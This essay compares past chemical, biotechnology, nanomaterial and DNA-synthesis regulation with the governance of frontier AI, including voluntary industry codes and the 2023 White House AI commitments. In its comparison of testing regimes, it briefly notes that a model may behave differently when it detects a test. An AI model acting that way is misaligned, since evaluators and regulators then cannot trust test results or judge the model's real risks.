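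EPA took between two and ten years to complete a testing rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2006) that EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. In thirty years it had banned or restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. EPA got more data by asking companies to volunteer it. From 1998 they did so for most of the 2,800 chemicals that they had reported making or importing in the largest amounts, but more than 200 of those chemicals had no company volunteer.

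A company had to notify EPA 90 days before it started producing a new chemical. Congress had dropped the Senate's demand for test results, so the notice had to include only the data the company already had, and companies generally did no tests. So EPA's scientists learned to predict a chemical's toxicity from its resemblance to molecules they already understood. The predictions were sometimes wrong, but they gave the agency a basis for acting before anyone was hurt.

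It is unclear how often EPA acted. GAO counted more than 3,600 new chemicals for which a review had led to some reduction in risk. Ten years later, Auer and colleagues wrote that EPA had regulated or required testing for over 30 per cent of more than 50,000 notices, or at least 15,000. The two counts probably use different definitions of action, and Auer and colleagues were describing the work of their own former agency. Even the lower figure means that American regulators have for decades been limiting new chemicals before they did any damage. Russell Train, the head of EPA, called the Act "preventive medicine" when it became law (EPA, *Train Sees New Toxic Substances Law as "Preventive Medicine"*, 1976), which was a fair description for new chemicals.

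### The asbestos ruling and the 2016 reform

Asbestos was a test of the Act's power over old chemicals. Doctors had long known that its fibres caused lung cancer, especially in workers. In 1989, after years of preparation, EPA issued a rule to ban almost all products that contained it. Manufacturers and others sued, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Act required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, and the court held that EPA had not properly assessed milder options before choosing a ban. Only the ban on new uses of asbestos survived, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*.

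EPA's lawyers concluded that the analysis the court wanted might make it impossible to regulate any existing chemical. Rothschild (2024), in the Harvard Environmental Law Review, writes that people long considered the Act a dead letter after this defeat. The agency stopped trying to ban chemicals under it. Instead, EPA encouraged manufacturers to withdraw a substance voluntarily, then issued a "significant new use" rule requiring companies to notify the agency before bringing it back. This worked for some flame retardants and for PFOS, a stain repellent that had spread through people and wildlife worldwide.

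The asbestos ban failed even though the harm from asbestos is among the best documented of any industrial material. The Act required EPA to prove that each restriction was worth its cost and that no less restrictive measure would be enough. A law passed in response to visible damage can still leave the regulator with too little power to act on later evidence.

Congress amended the Act in 2016, partly because of long-standing concerns that EPA lacked authority to obtain information and regulate (Yen and Bowers, 2021, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*). The amendments removed the "least burdensome" test, let EPA order testing without first writing a rule, and set deadlines for reviewing old chemicals. Under the original Act, a company could begin making a new chemical if EPA did nothing for 90 days. Now the company must wait for EPA to reach a decision about the risk. In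 March 2024, 35 years after it first tried to ban asbestos, EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind still imported, but gave some plants up to twelve years to stop using it.

### REACH and its tonnage steps

The European Union had a similar divide between old and new chemicals. Its earlier rules required more testing of a new chemical as the amount on the market grew, as GAO described in 2005, but they left roughly 100,000 older substances largely alone. REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) ended most of that difference. It took effect on 1 June 2007 after eight years of negotiation, according to Schierow (2007), in *Chemical Regulation in the European Union*. The heading of its Article 5 is "No data, no market". Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety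 data, and the requirements grow at each step:

| Tonnes per company per year | Main additions at this step | Deadline for most substances already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical and chemical properties; short tests on skin, bacteria, algae and water fleas | 2018 |
| 10 to 100 | 28-day animal study; short-term test on fish; written assessment of how to use the substance safely | 2018 |
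| 100 to 1,000 | 90-day animal study; effects on unborn young; long-term effects on water life | 2013 |
| 1,000 or more | Further reproductive studies; sometimes a cancer study | 2010 |

Some especially hazardous substances had to meet the 2010 deadline even at lower tonnages. Many older substances in the lowest tonnage band, however, need only physical and chemical data unless they show signs of being hazardous.

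Despite the rule of "no data, no market", a company may sell a substance in the upper bands while the agency decides which of the longer studies the company should carry out. The company submits a plan for these studies first, to avoid needless animal tests. Companies also produce and interpret their own data. At first the agency had to check only 5 per cent of the files in each band, but the European Commission later raised that minimum to 20 per cent.

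Stephenson (2009), in *Chemical Regulation*, told a House subcommittee that REACH, the European law, makes companies responsible for producing safety data, whereas the American Act of 1976 did not require them to test new chemicals. European regulators can keep a substance off the market if they lack information about it. In the United States before 2016, such a substance usually stayed on sale.

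Tonnage is a rough guide to how many people a chemical may reach. It can miss chemicals that are dangerous in tiny amounts, which is one reason regulators can also restrict particular substances separately under REACH. The AI Act's computing thresholds have a similar design. But a chemical's tonnage rises as sales grow, so its producer usually has time to run the next tests. A developer can release an AI model to millions of people on the first day, so any useful threshold has to apply before release.

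### Bhopal and the industry's own code

In December 1984 a toxic gas, methyl isocyanate, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people living nearby. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that made American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. The EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, so anyone can look up what a plant emits.

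The industry responded with Responsible Care, a voluntary code. It began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000, according to a case study by Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the problem the companies shared. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless firm could damage the reputation of a careful one.

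Members signed up to ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what a firm should do but let it decide how much to achieve. For example, a firm had to have a waste reduction programme, but cutting paper use in its offices was enough to comply. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, was partly responsible for the weak enforcement and is also an obstacle to a joint pause in AI.

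### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the new inventory to check this. Its figures for 1987 to 1996 covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, of which 130 firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. A pound of arsenic is more harmful than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report, which ranges from one pound for the most toxic substances to 5,000 pounds for the least toxic. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit in each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

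Firms that polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. After 1990, members' scores improved more slowly than those of other firms. The gap was 0.045 points a year, which is small on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, because that method relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They thought it safer to conclude that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

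Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in those ten years, so a member could truthfully report great progress. But non-members' yearly rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before, while members' was only about 2 points higher. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned critics' attention towards non-members. They also think membership could work as a "smoke screen", making a poor performer hard to tell from a good one.

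This comparison can mislead if firms join for reasons connected with their pollution. If a company joins because it is struggling to clean up, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for influences on a firm's decision to join that should not directly affect the plant they were measuring. Suppose New Jersey officials press Dow to clean up a plant there. Dow then has more reason to join Responsible Care, and if it does, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, even though the New Jersey officials have no power over it. Any change at the Louisiana plant is then more likely to result from the programme.

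Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme, using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year across the sample, so a member lost between three and four years of normal progress. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not spread to the firm's other plants, which will not always be true. An earlier version of the work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and mostly found no difference, though a few calculations showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent. The size of the harm is uncertain, but none of these studies found that joining made the average member cut its pollution faster.

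By contrast, membership appears to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the figure at only 0.66, but even that would save about $180 million a year. Companies may do more to prevent accidents because an explosion destroys their own plant and may kill their own staff, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from steady emissions. Similarly, in the two-developer example, the developer that would lose more in a disaster took more care. If this is right, a voluntary code works best where its members already have a strong reason to follow it.

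The industry accepted part of the criticism. When a student newspaper reported the research in 2002, the association's Terry Yosie replied that a modern management system and a security programme "with third-party verification" had replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). Outside certification became compulsory for members in 2005. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from King's university, cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's research with helping the programme "achieve its promise".

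Later studies do not support that credit. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years, though accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. Another likely reason for the lack of a detectable effect is that certifiers checked management systems. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without learning whether the waste went down, and a bad report would deter companies only if it led to a penalty. King and Lenox had asked for both informed outsiders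 and explicit sanctions, and pointed to the nuclear industry's own safety body, which had a government regulator behind it.

### How AI compares

Chemicals leave physical evidence. Doctors found Kepone in a worker's blood, investigators found it in river fish that the state had frozen years earlier, and the evidence led to one company and its contractor. Fraudulent messages written with AI carry no such marker, and the business that sold the AI product may have built it on a model that someone else trained. But Kepone was unusually easy to trace. If a chemical contributes to a common cancer twenty years after exposure, doctors can rarely tell that a chemical was involved, let alone who produced it. Harm from AI can be easier to trace than that, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can record every request and every action the model takes. Outsiders need access to those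 records, just as Virginia needed Allied's test results. The developer has no such records for models that people download and run themselves.

Chemical regulators also have tests that scientists in many countries accept. A 90-day animal study follows a written method, so a European official can use results from a laboratory in Japan. No test for dangerous abilities in AI has that standing yet, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The gap between chemical and AI testing was smaller in 1976. Train said of industrial chemicals that "we know so little--so abysmally little", and EPA's scientists developed their methods of prediction after the Act required them to review chemicals without data, so a legal duty to review can push people to invent tests. Chemists had the advantage that similar molecules often behave alike, whereas AI developers have repeatedly failed to predict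 what a larger version of a familiar model could do.

Toxicologists' test results for a molecule stay useful. Benzene is the same substance whoever makes it and whenever they make it, and under REACH all the producers of a substance normally register it together and share the data. By contrast, an AI developer may retrain a model after testing it, and a customer may connect it to email, a bank account or other software that the testers never tried. The closest equivalent in chemicals is a change of use. GAO found that a company's estimates of a chemical's production volume and uses could change greatly after EPA's review, and that the company usually did not have to report the change. Some familiar substances also behave differently when manufacturers make them as extremely small particles. A "significant new use" rule partly addresses such changes by requiring a new notice, and lawmakers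 could require something similar when a developer gives a model new tools. They would have to define "significant" narrowly, or regulators would receive more notices than they could review.

Frontier AI developers are few enough for inspectors to know each one well, which makes them easier to oversee than chemical companies. On average, more than 700 new chemicals entered American commerce each year, and a plant in a former petrol station could poison a river. Economists have also long argued that small groups cooperate more easily, since each member can see what the others do and gains more from the shared result. However, thousands of other companies adapt and sell the most capable models, and developers of downloadable models are only months behind. Allied had moved its most dangerous production to a contractor that regulators had never heard of, and an AI rule that covered only the largest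 developers could let them move risky work to companies outside the rule in the same way.

The most serious difference may be the size of the worst accident. Bhopal killed thousands of people, but governments and companies could still study what had gone wrong and change their rules. Some researchers fear AI disasters that would leave nobody able to do that. Chemicals law has also faced a global danger. In the 1970s scientists calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. EPA banned most of their use in spray cans in 1978, seven years before researchers reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Regulators acted on a theory in that case, and it helped that manufacturers could fill spray cans with something else.

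A smaller disaster also does not guarantee that others will learn from it. Banana growers in Guadeloupe and Martinique were still using Kepone's active ingredient in the early 1990s, and it has contaminated the islands' soil and drinking water. The United Nations did not ban the chemical until 2009, 34 years after the Hopewell plant closed, according to the Library of Virginia.

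## Three technologies where rules came before harm

Most chemicals law was written after damage had occurred, but people in other fields have tried to set rules while the harm was still hypothetical. Biologists suspended some of their own experiments in 1974. British and American officials asked makers of nanomaterials for safety data in 2006 and 2008, and received little. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA agreed in 2009 to screen their orders, and many of them now want governments to require their competitors to do the same. No known disaster has come from any of these technologies, so it is hard to say how much harm the rules prevented, though it is easier to find out who followed them and why.

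### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some researchers worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape the laboratory and spread, although nobody had fallen ill and nobody could estimate the odds.

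In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used bacteria to copy DNA from animal viruses. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, written 25 years later, calls the response to the new technique "remarkably swift". The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have kept to it.

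They gave up little by waiting, because few laboratories could do the experiments yet, no company sold anything made with the technique, and the pause was to last only until an international meeting had reviewed the risks. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique and were among those with the most to lose from a delay.

The meeting was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. About 140 people attended, mostly biologists, with some lawyers and journalists. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause to end without new rules, and Joshua Lederberg feared that any guidelines would become law. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists and their universities might have to pay damages if an experiment made someone ill. The next morning a large majority accepted a set of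 rules.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published the result. Its main principle was that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment:

| Estimated risk | Experiments it covered | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Ordinary hygiene of a medical laboratory |
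| Low | A new organism, but unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat than its host | Restricted entry; safety cabinets for work that makes droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, safety cabinets, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out |
| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers, changes of clothing, treated exhaust air |

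The scientists also wanted biological barriers, meaning host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. No such bacteria existed yet, so many experiments had to wait for Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who spent more than a year breeding a suitable strain. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, were off limits.

### Rules attached to research grants

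In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines modeled on the Asilomar statement. They were not law, but a university that took NIH money had to follow them and set up a committee to review its researchers' experiments. It could lose grants for a breach, which gave it a reason to watch its own staff. The guidelines reached nearly every academic molecular biologist in the United States, because nearly all of them depended on federal money. In 1981, after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, had put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without approval, NIH withdrew some of his funding.

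The rules became a burden when several teams competed to make insulin in bacteria. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed their samples and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of it only when *Science* reported it that September. In 1978 a Harvard team travelled to a British military laboratory because copying the human insulin gene required the strictest containment. Genentech, a privately funded start-up, avoided the strict rules for human genes by building the gene from chemicals instead. It was the first to make human insulin in bacteria.

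NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in people. Government researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. A revision in 1978 exempted many experiments and lowered the containment for others, and by the early 1980s most work needed only ordinary precautions. NIH could make these changes without asking Congress, which had considered more than a dozen bills on the subject and passed none. The guidelines were easy to reverse, as Collingridge wanted early decisions to be.

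People who worry about AI sometimes cite Asilomar as a case of scientists spotting a danger early and reducing it. MIRI, a Californian institute that studies risks from AI, asked the researcher Katja Grace to check this account. The danger seems to have been small, so the Asilomar guidelines probably prevented few accidents. They were still reasonable given what biologists knew in 1975, and the experiments that showed the risk was low took place under them.

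Critics have objected more to the agenda than to the rules. The organisers confined the meeting to laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Within months, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting a watershed in the regulation of the technique but says that its broader implications "remain controversial". The narrow agenda let the participants agree in four days, and a meeting about every use of genetic engineering might have agreed on nothing. But the organisers also wanted to do the experiments themselves. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that others could take part in such decisions. It held up some research at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied it, and the panel approved the work with a few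 extra safeguards.

The biologists followed the rules because their funder required it, because they feared lawsuits and legislation, and because the first pause was short. Frontier AI developers also fear legislation, but they get most of their money from investors and customers, so no agency can stop their work by withholding a grant. Their position is closer to Genentech's in 1978 than to Berg's in 1974.

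### Asking nanomaterial companies for data

Nanomaterials contain particles or fibres that are usually smaller than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). At that size, a familiar substance can behave in new ways. GAO found that by 2010 companies around the world were using nanomaterials in products across many industries. Early signs of danger included a 2008 report that long carbon nanotubes caused inflammation in mice much as asbestos fibres do.

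Regulators knew little about what was on the market. The American EPA treated a very fine version of a listed chemical as the same chemical, so companies usually did not have to notify the agency when they began selling one. Governments therefore asked companies to volunteer what they knew. From September 2006 to September 2008, the British environment department invited companies and universities to send whatever data they already had, and it received 13 submissions.

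DuPont, the American chemical company, and Environmental Defense, an advocacy group, meanwhile wrote their own rules. Their *Nano Risk Framework* of June 2007 set out six steps for a company: describing the nanomaterial and its uses, profiling its hazards and people's exposure to it over its whole life, evaluating the risks, choosing protective measures, documenting the decision, and reviewing that decision as new information arrived. If data were missing, the company was to assume the worst reasonable case until it had tested the material. DuPont made the framework compulsory for its own nanomaterials.

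The company had reason to care about its reputation. In December 2005, two months after announcing the partnership, it agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the EPA's charges that it had withheld data on another chemical. A coalition of trade unions and environmental groups rejected the draft framework, fearing that a voluntary scheme would delay binding rules. No other company had to use the framework, and no outsider checked whether a company had used it.

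EPA opened its own scheme on 28 January 2008. The *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008) invited companies to report existing information on an optional form and asked for volunteers to test some materials in depth. In *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008), the law firm WilmerHale argued that the industry had a common interest in taking part, and told clients that good data would replace "anecdotal and speculative information" and lead to more rational regulation.

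By December, 29 companies or associations had reported on 123 materials and another seven companies had promised to, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes NMSP Interim Report* (2009). Only four had agreed to the in-depth testing. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) said the programme "can be considered successful", but acknowledged that many of the gaps in safety data it was meant to fill remained. It also concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily, since only four had volunteered.

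In *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), the Environmental Defense Fund (formerly Environmental Defense) calculated that the submissions addressed less than 10 per cent of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials that EPA thought companies were probably selling. Companies had also marked much of the information as confidential.

Companies had a common interest in a well-informed regulator, as WilmerHale said, but a company that stayed out would benefit as much as one that took part. Taking part could also be risky. EPA noticed that 18 of the volunteered materials might count as new chemicals, in which case the makers should have notified the agency before producing them. Technology Law Source's *Interim Report Lukewarm Response to EPA's Nanoscale Material Stewardship Program* (2009) suggested that several participants would be relieved to read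 that the report was not official policy. Other companies could see that a submission might be used as evidence against the company that sent it.

Compulsory reporting came slowly. In February 2009, *Out of Hibernation* (Shudtz, 2009) reported that EPA would start considering how to use its legal powers to demand the data. From 2013, France required anyone who made, imported or distributed more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year to declare it, and it received more than 3,000 declarations in the first year. EPA adopted its own rule in January 2017, nine years after its voluntary scheme opened. The rule required companies to report once what they already knew about their nanomaterials, but not to run new tests.

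Reputation put pressure on DuPont to take part because the public knew its name, but it put little pressure on hundreds of small suppliers. Frontier developers are like DuPont in that journalists and governments would notice if one of them refused to join a reporting scheme. But they would have the same reason as the nanomaterial companies to leave out their worst results. A developer that volunteers evidence of a dangerous ability gives regulators a reason to act against its model, while a rival that never ran the test has nothing to disclose. Protecting companies that report honestly would remove part of that disadvantage, and requiring every developer to run the same test would remove most of it.

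### How DNA companies came to screen orders

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 scientists in New York State used DNA made this way to build infectious poliovirus without starting from a live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how suppliers responded. A few had already begun checking orders against lists of dangerous microbes, but many had not. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian*, using an invented company name, had a tiny fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, but the story showed suppliers that a real misuse of their products would harm them all.

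Seven companies formed a consortium that summer. They wanted to prevent misuse and to have sensible regulation in place before anything bad happened. An American law passed in 2004 was an example of the regulation they wanted to avoid. It punished unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus with at least 25 years in prison, but defined the virus so loosely that it arguably covered the vaccine. Suppliers feared that they could commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. The consortium worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious customers, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

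In 2009 competition nearly led the companies to adopt a weaker standard. A group of German suppliers had drafted a code under which a human expert would examine any worrying match. Experts were expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then proposed a faster and cheaper check. A computer alone would compare each order with a list of worrying sequences that the companies would update. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics pointed out that the cheaper method would catch less than many companies' existing checks, and its backers withdrew it within months. In November both companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept review by a human expert.

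It may have helped that the government was about to publish its own guidance, which it released in draft eight days later. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* mentions more than three years of consultation with the FBI and other agencies. There were also only five founders, few enough to agree among themselves, and together they made 80 per cent of all synthesised genes, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine.

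### What the protocol requires

Under the protocol, a member compares every order with a shared database of regulated microbes and toxins and with larger public databases. If there is a match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, refuse it or ask the customer for more information. The member also checks who the customer is. Anyone ordering DNA from a regulated microbe must belong to a genuine laboratory and explain what the DNA is for. Members keep records for eight years and report suspicious orders to the authorities.

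The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, but outsiders have little means of knowing how well they screen. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that a company must show it can screen when it joins but never has to pass another test. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, written by someone from a DNA company, calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system".

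In 2024 a team from MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers, 12 of them consortium members, were willing to send disguised pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus. The consortium called the test misleading because the suppliers knew that the orders came from well-known MIT laboratories. That objection is fair for the customer check, but it explains less about why the suppliers did not flag the sequences themselves. In 2025 a group that included Microsoft and several DNA companies showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software missed them. The group then wrote a patch, and the software flagged all but 3 per cent in a second test.

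The larger weakness is the companies outside the system. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), a report that argues for compulsory screening, cites an expert estimate that 20 per cent of orders still go unscreened. Coverage looks worse when counted by company. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify.

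The gap matters because a refused buyer can try another supplier. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen perfectly and a buyer with bad intentions picks suppliers at random. The chance of reaching one that does not screen is 20 per cent on the first attempt and 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³) within three. The buyer will eventually succeed if refusals have no consequences, but has only the first 20 per cent chance if a refusal brings a visit from the police.

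The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* likewise estimates that screening by roughly 80 per cent of suppliers would meaningfully reduce the risk, provided that outsiders cannot tell which suppliers do not screen. A buyer who can tell could order from those suppliers instead. This condition is awkward for regulators because honest researchers need a public list of approved suppliers, and anyone could use that list to identify the suppliers missing from it.

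### The cost of screening

Screening software costs little, and some of it is free. The main expense is the salary of the skilled person who reviews the matches, which has become a larger share of the price as DNA has become cheaper. A supplier that skips the review can charge less and deliver sooner. This advantage is far smaller than in the race example, where a fast developer took 80 of a market worth 100. That probably explains why most large suppliers have kept screening for more than fifteen years.

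Suppliers told Hovde and colleagues that their biggest burden was uncertainty about what counts as good enough. None of them wanted to spend more than its competitors on a standard that nobody had defined. Many suppliers support a clear rule because it would reduce that uncertainty and make cheaper competitors pay for screening too. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that large companies can bear compliance costs more easily and could use a rule to hold back smaller ones. Hovde and colleagues think this unlikely because screening tools are cheap and small suppliers mostly sell specialised products, for which screening is a minor expense.

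### Government rules in 2026

For most of this period the American government only gave advice. Its first guidance, in October 2010, was voluntary because officials wanted to be able to update it and to avoid creating a new regulator. Some companies thought it less strict than their existing practices. An official advisory board had suggested in 2006 that federally funded scientists should have to buy from suppliers that screen. A 2015 study recommended the same, but the government did not adopt the idea until 2024. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a requirement, due to begin on 26 April 2025, under which suppliers would simply declare that they complied. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days.

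The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, explains how it works in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, has verified. NIST will also send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them. A researcher who breaks the rule can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution, much as a violation could under the 1976 guidelines.

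| Place | State of the rules in late 2026 | Who has to screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded researchers |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary |
| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with penalties of up to 5 per cent of global revenue |
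| New Zealand | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms | Private suppliers, if the bill passes |

The American policy also affects foreign suppliers, who must comply if they want to sell to federally funded laboratories. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of purchases worldwide. But the policy does not cover privately funded work, so a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen. Private funding supports about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

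Scientists who welcomed the policy have pointed to other gaps. Wang (王, 2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules on benchtop machines apply only to new ones, so those already in laboratories remain open to misuse.

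Congress could require every DNA supplier to screen orders. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to do so in January 2026, and the House has a similar one, but neither has become law. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in signing an open letter asking for compulsory screening (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The AI companies have a real interest in screening, since a person who gets dangerous instructions from a model would usually still need the DNA. They also had little to lose by signing, because another industry would bear the burden of screening.

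DNA suppliers accepted early rules because one company's mistake could ruin all of them, because they expected legislation, and because screening was cheap. Frontier developers share the first two reasons. Some of what governments ask of them, such as reporting incidents, is also cheap, but holding back a finished model for months is not. Agreement was also easier for DNA suppliers because governments had already listed the microbes to look for, whereas AI developers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them.

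The funding condition would be harder to copy for AI. Federal money pays for much of the synthetic DNA that American laboratories buy, so a supplier that loses those customers may lose most of its American business. Government agencies buy AI models too, but most of a frontier developer's customers are private, so it could probably give up its federal contracts and keep growing.

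## Pledges and testing agreements with the White House

The United States government could not pressure frontier developers by withholding research grants, so in July 2023 President Joe Biden's White House asked them for promises. President Donald Trump's administration at first put speed ahead of safety, but in 2026 it also turned to voluntary arrangements: testing agreements, an executive order and a second set of promises.

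### The promises of 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, namely Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed alone in July 2024, which brought the total to 16. The text was three pages long and contained eight commitments:

| Aim | What each company promised |
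|---|---|
| Safe products | Have staff and outsiders try to make its models misbehave before release; share information about risks with governments and other companies |
| Secure systems | Protect the weights of unreleased models from theft; reward outsiders who report flaws |
| Public trust | Label AI-generated sound and images; publish what its models can and cannot do; research risks to society; apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change |

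The July version covered only models more powerful than the best models then available, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Read literally, it did not cover a company's next model if that model only matched the leading ones. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, so it also applied to companies behind the leaders.

The signatories said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law for frontier models. Biden's executive order of late 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's English-language channel. The voluntary promises remained in place because nobody withdrew them.

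### Scoring the companies

The White House had not set up any way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out from public documents. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. For example, they split the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited which staff could access the weights.

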